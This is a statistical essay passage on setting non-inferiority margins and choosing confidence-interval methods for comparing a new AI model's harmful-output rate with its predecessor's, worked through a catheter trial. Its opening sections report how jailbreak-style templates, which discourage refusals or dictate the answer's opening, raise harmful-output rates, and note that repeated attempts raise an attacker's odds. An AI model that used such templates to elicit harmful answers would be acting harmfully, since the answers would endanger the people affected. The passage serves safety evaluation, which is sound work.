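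Dividing a margin on difficult prompts by such a factor may be misleading, because a change to a model can affect some prompts much more than others. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues presented the same 472 harmful requests in three ways: plainly, in a template that discouraged refusals, and in one that dictated the opening words of the answer. The table shows the harmful-output rates before and after they reduced the number of active subnetworks in three models.

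| Model | Plain | Refusal discouraged | Opening dictated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7.6% → 7.6% | 46.6% → 65.0% | 79.9% → 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 12.3% → 15.7% | 43.6% → 50.2% | 45.3% → 43.0% |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 8.7% → 9.5% | 41.7% → 42.5% | 58.5% → 65.3% |

Both the differences and the ratios vary across a row. Qwen's 18-point rise does not show up on the plain requests. Harder prompts are not always the stricter test. DeepSeek's rate rose by 3.4 points on plain requests but fell when the template dictated the opening. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Even the plain requests ask for something harmful, so they are very different from ordinary traffic.

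The wording of a request also affects the probability of a harmful output, even when nobody is trying to trick the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used the language model Grok-3 to rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, much as different users might phrase them. It estimated the probability of a harmful output with importance sampling, which measures rare outcomes by producing them more often than usual and correcting for this afterwards. Rewriting a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. A margin of 1 percentage point may therefore be tiny compared with the harmful-output rate for one phrasing of a request but enormous compared with the rate for another.

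### Severe harms and the zero margin

A developer could use the same formula to set a separate margin for each category of harm, based on how many extra harmful outputs are acceptable. If 100 extra insulting responses per million are acceptable and one request in 100 is of the relevant kind, the margin is 1 percentage point. For help with biological weapons, the developer might accept only one extra harmful output per 100 million responses. If one request in a million is of this kind, the margin is again 1 percentage point, because the limit is 10,000 times stricter but the requests are also 10,000 times rarer.

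This result gives developers a reason to distrust averages for severe harms. Someone who wants dangerous help can ask repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 0.05% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 1% chance of at least one harmful answer. At 1.05% per attempt, the chance is 19%. Real attempts are not independent, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also suggests that repeated sampling could make attacks more efficient.

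One response is to set the margin at zero in the most severe categories, where a single answer could contribute to irreversible, large-scale harm. Any positive margin means the developer has agreed in advance to a possible increase. The FDA sets stricter margins for irreversible outcomes because of a similar concern, although those margins are still above zero.

A non-inferiority test with a margin of zero is a test of superiority, as the EMA notes in its draft. A new model with exactly the same harmful-output rate as its predecessor would pass a 5% test only about 5% of the time, no matter how many prompts the developer used. If the predecessor gave no harmful responses in the evaluation, no new model could pass.

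A zero margin requires every release to be demonstrably safer than the last. This is reasonable when the predecessor performs badly in a severe category. Once the predecessor's harmful-output rate is close to zero, the requirement becomes impossible to meet, and it would block a model that was just as safe and better in every other way.

A very small positive margin avoids this problem but needs a very large number of prompts. Developers can also set a ceiling for the new model that does not depend on its predecessor. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harm from medical answers, illustrates the use of a fixed threshold. It scored six models separately on harm from what they said and from what they left out. On the first measure, four models averaged below 0.5, while Llama 4 and Mistral Large scored about 0.6. A fixed ceiling does not become easier to meet after a bad predecessor or impossible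 to meet after a perfect one. But a ceiling alone would allow a model to be much worse than its predecessor while staying just below the limit, so there is a good case for using both a margin and a ceiling.

### Margins in published AI research

Researchers have used non-inferiority margins for AI systems, mostly to compare accuracy or quality. Their reasons for choosing a particular margin vary, and some are better than others.

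Some evaluations base their margin on the smallest difference their data can show. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an evaluation of models that make decisions, uses a preregistered margin of 2 points of accuracy and describes it as the smallest that its paired comparisons can show. The EMA's draft warns against this kind of reasoning in medicine. If a feasible trial cannot rule out an important loss, it says, researchers should admit this instead of choosing a margin they can achieve. The paper advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a human review, but following this advice requires more data.

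Before its analysis, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) set a margin of 0.005 in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the disease above one without it. The paper justifies the margin as too small to matter in practice, about a tenth of the main effect under study, and similar to the variation between training runs. The first reason is the important one, because the other two do not show that a loss is harmless.

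The closest parallel to M2 is in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators. Its margin is half the effect of an established method or twice the measurement noise, whichever is larger. On GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their descriptions, this gave margins of 5.55 points for one model and 3.70 for another. Half the effect was larger in every case. The rule is still questionable, because a sufficiently noisy measurement would widen the margin, possibly beyond the whole effect.

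The 2-point margin in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) has a weaker justification. The researchers note that it is tighter than the margins of three clinical trials, which range from about 3.5 to 12 points. One of those trials compared doses and durations of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. Its 8-point margin reflects the consequences of treatment failure in those children, so it does not help determine how much error is tolerable in a detection model.

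When the margin is chosen also matters. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), a comparison of compressed models that write code, discloses that the researchers chose its 3-point margin after seeing the data. They argue that the margin is smaller than the 5.2 points gained by moving to a larger model, and they report that every verdict stays the same for margins from 2.6 to 3.1 points, which is a narrow range. For two of the model sizes, one test gave a p-value of 0.051 and another gave 0.041, so the verdict at the 5% level also depended on the test used.

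*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of claims that compression preserves performance, counts a number as a stated margin only if someone could have written it down as a threshold before running the evaluation. A reported loss of 1 point is a result, so it cannot also be the tolerance used to judge that result. But setting a margin in advance does not guarantee a conclusive answer. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents that must follow policies, declared a margin of 0.10 on the agents' reward in advance, then concluded that its 15 tasks were too few to establish non-inferiority.

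*SafeStart* is the only example here that applies a margin to harmful outputs. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues chose a margin of 3 points after running the first two models, and their description of the statistical methods gives no reason for it. The margin is slightly above 2.75 points, the largest net change they saw when they reran unmodified models with the prompts in a different order. A much smaller margin would therefore have been hard to use, but this does not make a 3-point rise in harmful outputs acceptable.

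The team later tested its repair, which runs all the usual subnetworks at the start of each response, on 889 new requests. The team fixed the margin and the analysis before any model responded. With the repair, the harmful-output rate was 0.6 points higher than in the original model for Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.8 points higher for OLMoE, and both passed. DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed because its observed rise of 2.6 points was too close to the 3-point margin to rule out a true rise of 3 points.

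The relative increase that the 3-point margin allows depends on the model and the prompts. Qwen1.5-MoE had a baseline rate of 46.6% under the template that discouraged refusals, so the margin would allow about 6% more harmful responses. Qwen3-30B, another model in the study, gave harmful responses to only 1.3% of the plain requests, so the same margin would allow its rate to more than triple.

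## Tests and intervals for the difference between two rates

Once a developer has chosen a margin, a non-inferiority test checks whether the upper confidence limit for d is below it. Statisticians have devised many formulas for that limit, which nearly agree when both models produce plenty of harmful outputs but can disagree when harmful outputs are rare. The standard formulas assume that each model answers its own independent sample of prompts. Comparisons in which both models answer the same prompts require different formulas.

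The choice of method can change the conclusion, as a 2013 medical trial shows. Doctors often recommend pulling the patient's shoulders back when inserting a catheter into a large vein under the collarbone. Kim and colleagues tested whether a neutral position was non-inferior, with a margin of 5 percentage points. The procedure failed in 8 of 181 patients in the neutral position (4.42%) and in 7 of 181 with their shoulders back (3.87%). If we treat the neutral position as the new model, the observed difference is +0.55 points. The team's published interval supports non-inferiority, but Hawila and Berg reanalysed the data with three other methods, and all three led to the opposite conclusion.

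### The Wald method

The simplest interval takes the observed difference and adds or subtracts a multiple of its estimated standard error:

d̂ ± z · √( p̂_new(1 − p̂_new)/n_new + p̂_old(1 − p̂_old)/n_old )

Here p̂_new and p̂_old are the observed rates, n_new and n_old are the numbers of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Statisticians call this the Wald method. *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, a reanalysis of 11 trials, calls it the simplest and most popular choice. It is also the default in the statistical software SAS, according to *Testing Hypotheses for Equivalence and Non-inferiority with Binary and Survival Outcomes* (Gardiner, 2020).

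In the catheter trial, the standard error is 2.09 points, so the upper limit is 0.55 + 1.96 × 2.09 = 4.66 points, which is below the 5-point margin. The observed difference is 2.12 standard errors below the margin, which gives a p-value of 0.017, so the neutral position passes the non-inferiority test at the 2.5% level.

The method's weakness is that it estimates the standard error from the observed rates. If the new model happens to produce unusually few harmful responses in the sample, both its observed rate and the estimated uncertainty of that rate are too low. The test then overstates both the model's safety and the strength of the evidence for it. If neither model produces any harmful responses, the estimated standard error is zero, the interval runs from 0 to 0, and the new model passes with any positive margin, even if each model answered only one prompt.

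Two common adjustments keep the same basic formula. The Agresti–Caffo method adds one imaginary harmful response and one imaginary harmless response to each sample before applying the formula, which prevents a standard error of zero. The Hauck–Anderson method extends each end of the interval by 1 divided by twice the smaller sample size. In the catheter trial, these methods give upper limits of 4.86 and 4.93 points, so the neutral position still passes.

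### The score test

The observed rates behind the Wald standard error may be much closer together than the null hypothesis allows. The score test instead calculates the standard error as if the true difference were exactly M:

Z(M) = (M − d̂) / √( p̃_new(1 − p̃_new)/n_new + p̃_old(1 − p̃_old)/n_old )

A large Z(M) is evidence for non-inferiority, and the p-value comes from the normal distribution. The constrained estimates p̃_new and p̃_old are the pair of rates, among all pairs exactly M apart, that makes the observed counts most probable.

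To find them, the analyst writes p for p̃_old and p + M for p̃_new, then looks for the p at which the probability of the observed counts stops rising and begins to fall. This happens where

n_new(p̂_new − p − M) / [(p + M)(1 − p − M)] + n_old(p̂_old − p) / [p(1 − p)] = 0

Multiplying out the fractions turns this into a cubic equation. With k = n_new/n_old, it is ap³ + bp² + cp + e = 0, where:

- a = 1 + k
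- b = −[1 + k + k·p̂_new + p̂_old − M(k + 2)]
- c = M² − M(1 + k + 2p̂_old) + k·p̂_new + p̂_old
- e = M(1 − M)p̂_old

Gardiner gives the same cubic for success rates, with the sign of M reversed.

For the catheter trial, the equation is approximately 2p³ − 1.9329p² − 0.0185p + 0.00184 = 0. Its solutions are −0.035, 0.027 and 0.975. A rate cannot be negative, and 0.975 would put the other rate above 100%, so p̃_old is 2.67% and p̃_new is 7.67%. These rates are higher on average than the observed ones, and below 50%, higher rates vary more from sample to sample, so the standard error rises from 2.09 to 2.31 points. Z falls to 1.92 and the p-value becomes 0.027, so the neutral position narrowly fails the non-inferiority test.

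Inverting the test means solving the cubic again for each value of d. The upper limit is 5.10 points here, the value of d at which Z equals 1.96.

Martín Andrés and Herranz Tejedor (2024), in a comment on Hawila and Berg's paper, credit Mee with proposing this statistic in 1984 and Miettinen and Nurminen with publishing an explicit formula for the constrained estimates a year later. Miettinen and Nurminen also multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by N/(N − 1), where N is the total sample size. With 362 patients, this changes the upper limit only slightly, to 5.11 points. Farrington and Manning later described the same test for non-inferiority trials. The interval that usually goes with their name uses the standard error calculated at M for every value of d, and its upper limit is 5.09 points. Because Mee's test uses the same standard error at M, the test and this interval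 always agree on whether the new treatment passes.

### Newcombe's interval

Newcombe's method uses a Wilson interval for each rate, which is a score interval for a single proportion. Its limits are the values of p that satisfy

|p − p̂| = z · √( p(1 − p)/n )

The standard error here depends on the hypothesised rate p instead of the observed rate p̂, so the interval has a positive width even when the sample contains no harmful responses.

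Let l and u be the lower and upper Wilson limits. The true difference would be larger than the observed one if the new model's rate were higher than it appeared, the old model's rate were lower, or both. Newcombe treats the two possible errors like the perpendicular sides of a right-angled triangle, because independent errors combine in this way:

upper limit = d̂ + √( (u_new − p̂_new)² + (p̂_old − l_old)² )

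lower limit = d̂ − √( (p̂_new − l_new)² + (u_old − p̂_old)² )

In the catheter trial, the Wilson interval is 2.26% to 8.48% for the neutral position and 1.89% to 7.77% for the usual one. The upper limit for the neutral position is 4.06 points above its observed rate, and the lower limit for the usual position is 1.98 points below its own. The square root of the sum of the squares of these two distances is 4.52 points. The upper limit for the difference is therefore 0.55 + 4.52 = 5.07 points, and the neutral position fails the non-inferiority test.

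Newcombe's method needs only a calculator, but it is not derived by inverting a test of the difference. It gives a decision at each margin but no p-value of its own.

### Chan's exact test

The score test uses a better standard error than the Wald method but still relies on the normal distribution to turn Z into a p-value. This approximation can be poor when counts are small. The alternative is to add up the binomial probabilities of every result at least as favourable to the new model as the observed result.

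These probabilities depend on the predecessor's true rate, which nobody knows. Fisher's exact test fixes the total number of harmful responses, which removes the unknown rate from the calculation if both models share it. Hawila and Berg explain that this does not work for a positive margin, so a non-inferiority test needs another approach.

Suissa and Shuster proposed one in 1985 for tests of equal rates. As *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) describes it, their p-value is the largest tail probability across all possible values of the unknown rate. Chan extended the idea to positive margins in 1998. His test has four steps:

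1. Calculate Z(M) for every possible pair of counts. With 181 patients per group there are 182 × 182 = 33,124 pairs.
2. Mark every pair whose Z(M) is at least as large as the observed one.
3. Choose a value for p_old, set p_new = p_old + M, and add the probabilities of all the marked pairs.
4. Repeat the third step for every p_old from 0 to 1 − M. The largest sum is the p-value.

In symbols, with x and y for the new and old counts,

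p-value = max over p_old of Σ C(n_new, x)(p_old + M)^x (1 − p_old − M)^(n_new − x) · C(n_old, y) p_old^y (1 − p_old)^(n_old − y)

where the sum covers the marked pairs. Because the p-value allows for the worst baseline rate, the type I error can't exceed the chosen level whatever the true rate is.

In the catheter trial, the sum is 0.0252 when the baseline failure rate is set to its constrained estimate, 2.67%. The maximum over all baseline rates is at least this large, so the result is not significant at the 2.5% level. Under a normal approximation, the maximum is about 0.029 and occurs at a baseline failure rate near 37%.

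That baseline is implausible for a procedure that failed in about 4% of patients, and the example illustrates the usual objection to worst-case tests. Berger and Boos's partial remedy is to search only a confidence interval for the unknown rate, then add a small amount to the p-value in case the interval misses the true rate. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (Baas, Racah and colleagues, 2025) uses a 99.95% confidence interval, so the addition is only 0.0005. This adjustment would not make the result for the neutral position significant, because a baseline of 2.67% is plausible and already gives a p-value above 0.025.

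The sum can rise and fall several times as the baseline changes, and Baas and colleagues warn that common optimisation algorithms may stop at a peak that is not the highest. Chan suggested dividing the baseline's range into 1,000 equal steps and checking each one.

### Barnard's conditions

Chan's procedure examines only pairs of rates that are exactly M apart. But the null hypothesis also covers new models that are worse than that, and a valid test has to limit the error for all of them. The shortcut works because of two conditions that Barnard proposed in 1947. Applied to harmful outputs, they require that a result which passes must still pass if:

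- the new model gives one harmful response fewer, or
- the predecessor gives one harmful response more.

Suppose the margin is 5 points, the predecessor's true rate is 5% and the new model's is 12%. We can model each of the new model's responses with a random number between 0 and 1, where the response is harmful if the number is below 0.12. If we lower the threshold to 0.10 and keep the same random numbers, some harmful responses become harmless and no harmless ones become harmful. Every sample that passed before still passes, by the condition on the new model. The probability of passing is therefore at least as high when d is 5 points as when it is 7.

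The same argument applies to any pair of rates with d above M. Lowering p_new until the difference equals M can only make a false pass more likely, so the worst case lies on the boundary d = M. The computer therefore only has to search over one unknown rate instead of two.

This argument uses only the condition on the new model, and a similar one uses only the condition on the predecessor. Hawila and Berg cite a proof by Frick that either condition is enough. Martín Andrés and Herranz Tejedor report having proved in 2004 that the score statistic satisfies both conditions.

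The Wald method can violate the condition on the predecessor. Suppose each model answers six prompts and the margin is 12 points. If neither gives a harmful response, the Wald interval has zero width and the new model passes. If the predecessor gives one harmful response and the new model still gives none, the upper limit rises to 13.2 points, and the new model fails because its predecessor did worse.

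### The Chan–Zhang interval

Chan and Zhang turned the exact test into an interval in 1999. Its upper limit is the largest difference d for which the exact one-sided p-value is above 0.025. In the catheter trial, the p-value at 5 points is above 0.025, so the upper limit must exceed 5 points. Hawila and Berg found their interval fairly similar to the score interval.

The interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it sometimes includes a margin that the test it comes from would reject, because the exact p-value can rise and fall as d changes. For moderate samples, Hawila and Berg report computing times from several minutes to several hours, depending on the precision, whereas the score interval takes seconds.

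The table gives the results for the catheter trial. The exact p-value comes from the normal approximation described above.

| Method | Upper 95% limit, in points | p-value at M = 5 | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 4.66 | 0.017 | Yes |
| Agresti–Caffo | 4.86 | – | Yes |
| Hauck–Anderson | 4.93 | – | Yes |
| Newcombe | 5.07 | – | No |
| Score (Mee) | 5.10 | 0.027 | No |
| Score (Miettinen–Nurminen) | 5.11 | 0.027 | No |
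| Chan's test and Chan–Zhang interval | above 5 | about 0.029 | No |

All the upper limits are close to 5, and a different outcome for one patient would have made the methods agree. The neutral position would have been non-inferior by every method in the table with seven failures, and by none of them with nine.

### True error rates

We can check an approximate method by calculating its type I error rate. For any pair of true rates that are M apart, this is the total probability of all the results that pass. Suppose the true failure rates in a trial the size of Kim's were 2.67% and 7.67%, so that the new position was worse by exactly the margin. Using the Wald method, we would still declare it non-inferior 3.4% of the time, compared with the nominal 2.5%. Using the score test, we would do so 2.1% of the time.

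The errors can be far larger in small samples. Hawila and Berg calculated the highest error rate across all possible baselines for two small designs, each with a nominal rate of 2.5%:

| Design | Wald | Score | Chan's exact test | Chan–Zhang interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 patients, margin of 12 points | 46.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 18 new and 25 old patients, margin of 10 points | 15.0% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

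The very high figures for the Wald method arise because its interval has zero width when neither group has any failures, and the new treatment then passes as non-inferior. Suppose the old treatment never fails and the new one fails 12% of the time. The probability that all six patients on the new treatment do well is 0.88⁶, or 46.4%. The corresponding probability for the other design is 0.9¹⁸, or 15.0%.

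This is a serious problem for safety evaluations, where both models may well produce no harmful responses. If each model answers n prompts, the predecessor is never harmful, and the new model's harmful-output rate equals the margin M, the Wald method wrongly passes the new model with a probability of at least (1 − M)ⁿ. This lower bound is 20% for 53 prompts and a margin of 3 percentage points. A large number of prompts does not help if the margin is correspondingly small. With 10,000 prompts and a margin of 0.01 percentage points, the bound is 37%.

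The score and Newcombe intervals do not have this defect, because they keep a positive width even when neither model gives a harmful response. The score test can still exceed its nominal error rate, but only slightly in these designs (3.0% and 2.8% in the table).

### Unequal numbers of prompts

A developer may have many more graded responses from the previous release than from the new one. This imbalance affects the approximate methods differently.

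*Analysis of two Binomial Proportions in Non-inferiority Confirmatory Trials* (Lakkis and Lakkis, 2022) calculates true error rates for 72 combinations of sample size, margin and baseline. The table shows some of the results for a predecessor with a true failure rate of 5% and a margin of 5 points. These results use a nominal error rate of 2.5% and sample sizes chosen to give 80% power.

| New and old sample sizes | Wald | Agresti–Caffo | Newcombe | Score |
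|---|---|---|---|---|
| 289 and 578 | 3.41% | 2.81% | 2.17% | 2.17% |
| 334 and 334 | 2.85% | 2.62% | 2.41% | 2.41% |
| 414 and 207 | 2.14% | 2.49% | 2.90% | 2.55% |

The Wald method performs worst when the new model has the smaller sample. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the new model, and a chance shortage of harmful responses lowers both its observed rate and the estimated standard error. When the predecessor has the smaller sample, a chance excess of harmful responses from it makes the new model look better but also raises the standard error, which makes the test harder to pass.

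Newcombe's interval and the score test err in the other direction. With a margin of 10 points and twice as many patients on the new treatment, the score test's error rate rose from 2.39% when the old treatment failed in 75% of patients to 2.82% when it failed in 5%. Lakkis and Lakkis regard this as a systematic fault, but the Wald method's worst error rate in their tables was much higher, at 4.03%.

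*Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint* (2026) found that doubling the size of only one group can increase the error rate of methods that reduce to the Wald test for simple proportions. A developer who has 500 responses from the new model and adds thousands from the predecessor will estimate d more precisely, but the Wald method may become less reliable.

A further refinement corrects the score test for skewness. When a rate is close to zero, the distribution of the count has a longer tail on the high side, which the symmetrical normal curve does not reflect. The documentation for ratesci compares the corrected test with the standard chi-squared test for equal rates, whose error rate can be far above the nominal level when one group is at least four times as large as the other. Across a range of small and medium samples, the chi-squared test's error rate was above the nominal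 5% in 44% of cases and above 5.5% in 11%. For the corrected test, it was above 5% in 22% of cases and above 5.5% in 3%. These figures are for two-sided tests with no margin, so they are only indirect evidence for using the correction in non-inferiority tests.

### The exact likelihood score test

Lakkis and Lakkis made their comparison to support a method that is intermediate between the score test and Chan's test. The method follows the first three steps of Chan's test, but instead of searching for the worst baseline rate, it uses only the constrained estimate from the cubic equation. Storer and Kim proposed this method in 1990 for testing whether two rates are equal. Kang and Chen extended it to non-inferiority in 2000 but studied no more than 100 patients per group. Lakkis and Lakkis tested it on larger trials and added a matching interval.

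For the catheter trial, the p-value is 0.0252, the sum that Chan's procedure gives at a baseline of 2.67%, so the neutral position narrowly fails the non-inferiority test.

Across the 72 combinations, the method came closer to the nominal 2.5% than any of the others:

| Method | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate | Share of cases above 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood score | 2.31% | 2.58% | 8% |
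| Score | 2.05% | 2.84% | 42% |
| Newcombe | 2.05% | 2.97% | 69% |
| Agresti–Caffo | 2.38% | 3.08% | 74% |
| Wald | 1.98% | 4.03% | 49% |
| Hauck–Anderson | 1.21% | 3.05% | 14% |

The method is also fast. On a laptop, it took less than 30 seconds to analyze a trial with 1,000 patients, and one to two minutes for trials with slightly more than 2,000.

Calling Lakkis and Lakkis's test "exact" is misleading, because its error rate can exceed the nominal level. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, found at least four meanings of "exact" in the statistical literature. Lakkis and Lakkis use the word for a test that calculates binomial probabilities directly. Under the stricter meaning, which Chan's test meets and theirs does not, an exact test's error rate must never exceed the nominal level.

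A more important limitation for AI developers is that these results provide little evidence about a predecessor with a harmful-output rate of 0.05%. In all 72 cases, the old treatment failed in at least 5% of patients and the margin was at least 5 points. Plugging in one estimated rate may work less well when the estimate rests on only two or three harmful responses. Each case also used a single baseline rate, so the highest figures in the table are not worst cases.

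### Which method to use

For small samples, reviewers tend to favour exact methods that search over the unknown rate. Fay and Hunsberger report that a 2015 review by Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake recommended intervals of this kind based on a two-sided score statistic. A developer who wants to show non-inferiority should instead use a version built from two one-sided tests, because a two-sided test does not limit the error at the upper end to 2.5%. Fay and Hunsberger recommend such intervals whenever the direction of a difference matters.

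However, they prefer a different exact test from Chan's for the risk difference. It ranks the possible results by the observed difference in rates and breaks ties in a way that respects Barnard's conditions. Because this ranking is the same at every margin, the test avoids a type of contradiction that Chan's test is prone to.

Baas and colleagues recommend a newer exact test for trials with up to about 300 participants in total. A computer selects the set of passing results that maximises average power while keeping the error rate within its limit. In one comparison, with 150 participants per group and true rates of 1% and 7%, the test had 80% power and Fisher's exact test had 70%. That comparison tested for any difference, but the method also works with a margin. Finding the set of passing results can take up to two hours, but this is needed only once for each pair of sample sizes.

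The score method is the usual recommendation for trials with hundreds of participants per group. Lakkis and Lakkis prefer their own method, but they cite a 2009 commentary by Nurminen and Newcombe that strongly recommends the Miettinen–Nurminen interval. Gardiner describes the Farrington–Manning test as the preferred choice for non-inferiority. Hawila and Berg recommend their own interval, which adjusts the score interval to match Chan's test, but Martín Andrés and Herranz Tejedor dispute its merits. None of these sources recommends the plain Wald method for non-inferiority tests.

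Recommendations based on sample size can mislead an AI developer because they come mostly from trials in which many patients had the outcome. When an outcome is rare, the accuracy of the normal approximation depends on how many times it occurs, not just on the number of participants. An evaluation with 10,000 prompts and three harmful responses is therefore more like a small trial than a large one. The score interval is a reasonable default when each model gives dozens of harmful responses. If there are only a handful, the developer should use an exact test, especially if it wants to guarantee that the test's error rate is no higher than stated.

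Axelsson advises registering the type of interval in advance, and the number of available methods is another reason to do so. The R function *test.NI.binary*, which performs non-inferiority tests, offers 22 methods for the risk difference alone. In the catheter trial, an analyst who was free to choose the method afterwards could have reported either conclusion.

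## When intervals at different confidence levels are nested

A developer may report results from a single method at several confidence levels, because some regulators and readers want 90% intervals and others want 95%. Readers will assume that a 95% interval contains the 90% interval from the same data. If it didn't, a new model could pass a non-inferiority test at a strict level and fail it at a looser one. Most methods in use, including the approximate ones, prevent this, but a few exact methods do not.

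### Four properties

A test and its intervals can agree with themselves in four ways:

- **Unbroken:** the differences that the test does not reject form a single interval without gaps.
- **Nested:** each interval contains every interval at a lower confidence level.
- **Coherent in the margin:** evidence that suffices for a strict margin also suffices for every looser one.
- **Compatible:** the test rejects a difference exactly when the interval excludes it.

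Fay and Hunsberger prove that compatibility requires both nesting and coherence. Their theorem applies to a test and an interval from the same procedure, where the interval is the smallest one containing every difference the test does not reject.

The argument for nesting is by contradiction. Suppose a one-sided 96% interval excludes a difference of 3 points but the 95% interval includes it. If the test and interval are compatible, the p-value for 3 points must be at most 0.04 because the 96% interval excludes that difference, and above 0.05 because the 95% interval includes it, which is impossible.

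The argument for coherence relies on the fact that a one-sided interval contains every difference below its upper limit. If the test rejects a difference of 3 points, a compatible interval must end at or below 3. That interval also excludes 4 points, so the test must reject 4 as well.

Fay and Hunsberger state the theorem for exact tests, but neither argument depends on the test's error rate, so both also apply to asymptotic tests.

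A one-sided test is coherent in the margin exactly when the differences it does not reject form an unbroken set at every confidence level. If the p-value never rises as the margin widens, this set runs from −100 points up to some limit. If the p-value rises anywhere, the test rejects one margin but not a looser one at some confidence level. Nesting is a weaker property that a test can have without being coherent.

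### Why one p-value function is enough

Let p(d) be the p-value for the hypothesis that the true difference is d or more, and let C(α) be the set of differences d with p(d) > α. Let α′ < α be a second level, which corresponds to higher confidence.

1. If d is in C(α), then p(d) > α.
2. Since α > α′, it follows that p(d) > α′, so d is also in C(α′).
3. Hence C(α′) contains all of C(α).

Lowering α can add differences to the set but cannot remove any. If the set has gaps, the analyst fills them by including every difference between its lowest and highest points. Adding differences cannot raise the lowest point or reduce the highest, so the filled intervals are nested too. Thulin and Zwanzig (2017), in *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for parameters of discrete distributions*, define their intervals with the gaps filled and note that this guarantees nesting.

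The proof holds however p(d) is calculated, as long as each difference d has one p-value and the analyst uses it at every confidence level. The p-value could come from a sum of binomial probabilities, a normal approximation or even a bad formula. Asymptotic tests therefore produce nested intervals for the same reason as exact tests. A two-sided interval made from two one-sided tests is also nested, because it is the overlap of two sets that are each nested across confidence levels.

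In the catheter trial, for example, the score test's p-value for a difference of 5 points is 0.027. This is below 0.05, the one-sided cut-off for a 90% interval, so that interval excludes 5 points. The cut-off is 0.025 for a 95% interval and 0.005 for a 99% interval, so both of those include 5 points.

Chan's exact test also satisfies the condition. It ranks the possible results separately for each value of d, so its p-value can rise when the margin widens, as in an example by Röhmel. But the ranking does not depend on the confidence level, so each d has one p-value and the Chan–Zhang intervals are nested.

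Conversely, if a family of intervals is nested, we can define the p-value of a difference as the level α at which the interval stops including it. Without nesting, a difference may leave the interval, return and leave again as α rises, which would give it several p-values. Thulin and Zwanzig found this problem in two published intervals for the mean of a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events.

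### A broken set that is still nested

The most common two-sided version of Fisher's exact test is the Fisher–Irwin test, which adds up the probabilities of all results that are no more likely than the observed one. Fay and Hunsberger apply it to data with 7 events among 262 people in one group and 30 among 494 in the other. The odds ratio, here the odds in the smaller group divided by those in the larger, is about 0.42. The test gives these p-values for three hypotheses close to equality:

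| Hypothesised odds ratio | p-value | Rejected at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05005 | No |
| 1.00 | 0.04996 | Yes |
| 1.01 | 0.05006 | No |

The test rejects an odds ratio of 1 but not ratios slightly below or above it. The values it does not reject run from 0.177 to 0.993 and from 1.006 to 1.014.

The gap arises because the set of results that are no more likely than the observed one changes with the hypothesis. The p-value jumps whenever a result is added to or removed from this set. Between jumps it changes smoothly, sometimes in the opposite direction, so it can fall below 0.05 and then rise above it again.

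The sets are nevertheless nested. If we raise the confidence level from 95% to 95.01%, the cut-off falls to 0.0499. An odds ratio of 1 has a p-value of 0.04996, so the 95.01% set includes it as well as every value in the 95% set.

The filled 95% interval, which runs from 0.177 to 1.014, is incompatible with the test because it includes 1, a value the test rejects at the 5% level. The p-value alone would lead a reader to conclude that the groups differ, but the interval alone would not.

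Software can also cause this disagreement by using one method for the p-value and another for the interval. Fay (2010), in *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data*, argues that the two should match as far as possible. By default, the versions of R and SAS that Fay and Hunsberger examined pair a Fisher–Irwin p-value with an interval built from two one-sided Fisher tests.

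The one-sided version of Fisher's test has no such gap, because it counts results in only one direction and its p-value changes monotonically with the hypothesised odds ratio. This is another reason to use one-sided tests for non-inferiority.

### Nested intervals that do not grow

Nested intervals at different confidence levels can be identical. Thulin and Zwanzig call intervals strictly nested if a higher confidence level always gives a longer interval. They prove that a broad class of exact two-sided intervals lacks this stronger property.

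One of their examples uses a Poisson count of 9 and a test that, like the Fisher–Irwin test, orders results by their probability. The p-value is 0.0722 for a mean of 4.954163 and 0.1071 for a mean of 4.954164. No mean in this region has a p-value between those figures, so the lower limit is the same at 90% confidence as at 92%. The upper limit can also stay the same when the confidence level changes. Sometimes both limits do, and it is then unclear which confidence level to report.

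Strict nesting can fail at commonly used confidence levels. For the Blaker interval, a short exact interval for a single proportion, Thulin and Zwanzig examined sample sizes from 7 to 100 and could guarantee strict nesting for every possible result only at confidence levels above 99%. The older Clopper–Pearson interval, which splits the error equally between its two ends, is always strictly nested. They recommend it for that reason, though it tends to be longer.

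### What monotonicity adds

A test statistic is monotone in the hypothesised difference d if it only rises, or only falls, as d increases. The nesting proof doesn't require monotonicity, but when the statistic is monotone, its p-value crosses the cut-off once on each side of the observed difference. The interval then has no gaps to fill, so it is compatible with the test. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) uses the same idea, replacing tests that might leave gaps among the unrejected values with monotone ones.

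The Wald statistic (d − d̂)/SE is monotone in d because its standard error does not depend on d. Monotonicity is harder to prove for the score statistic, whose standard error also changes with d. In the catheter trial, raising d from 4.2 to 6.9 points increases the numerator by 74% and the standard error by only 9%, so the statistic rises from 1.62 to 2.59. A proof has to show that, for any data, the standard error never grows fast enough to make the statistic fall.

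Because the formula is complex, Hawila and Berg checked the statistic numerically instead of attempting a proof. They tested every possible result with up to 100 patients per group, in steps of one percentage point of d, and found no reversals. This check could miss a reversal within a step, and it does not cover an evaluation with thousands of prompts. But Martín Andrés and Herranz Tejedor report that they had already proved monotonicity in 2004. With that proof, the score test has all four properties at any sample size.

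### Checking the common intervals

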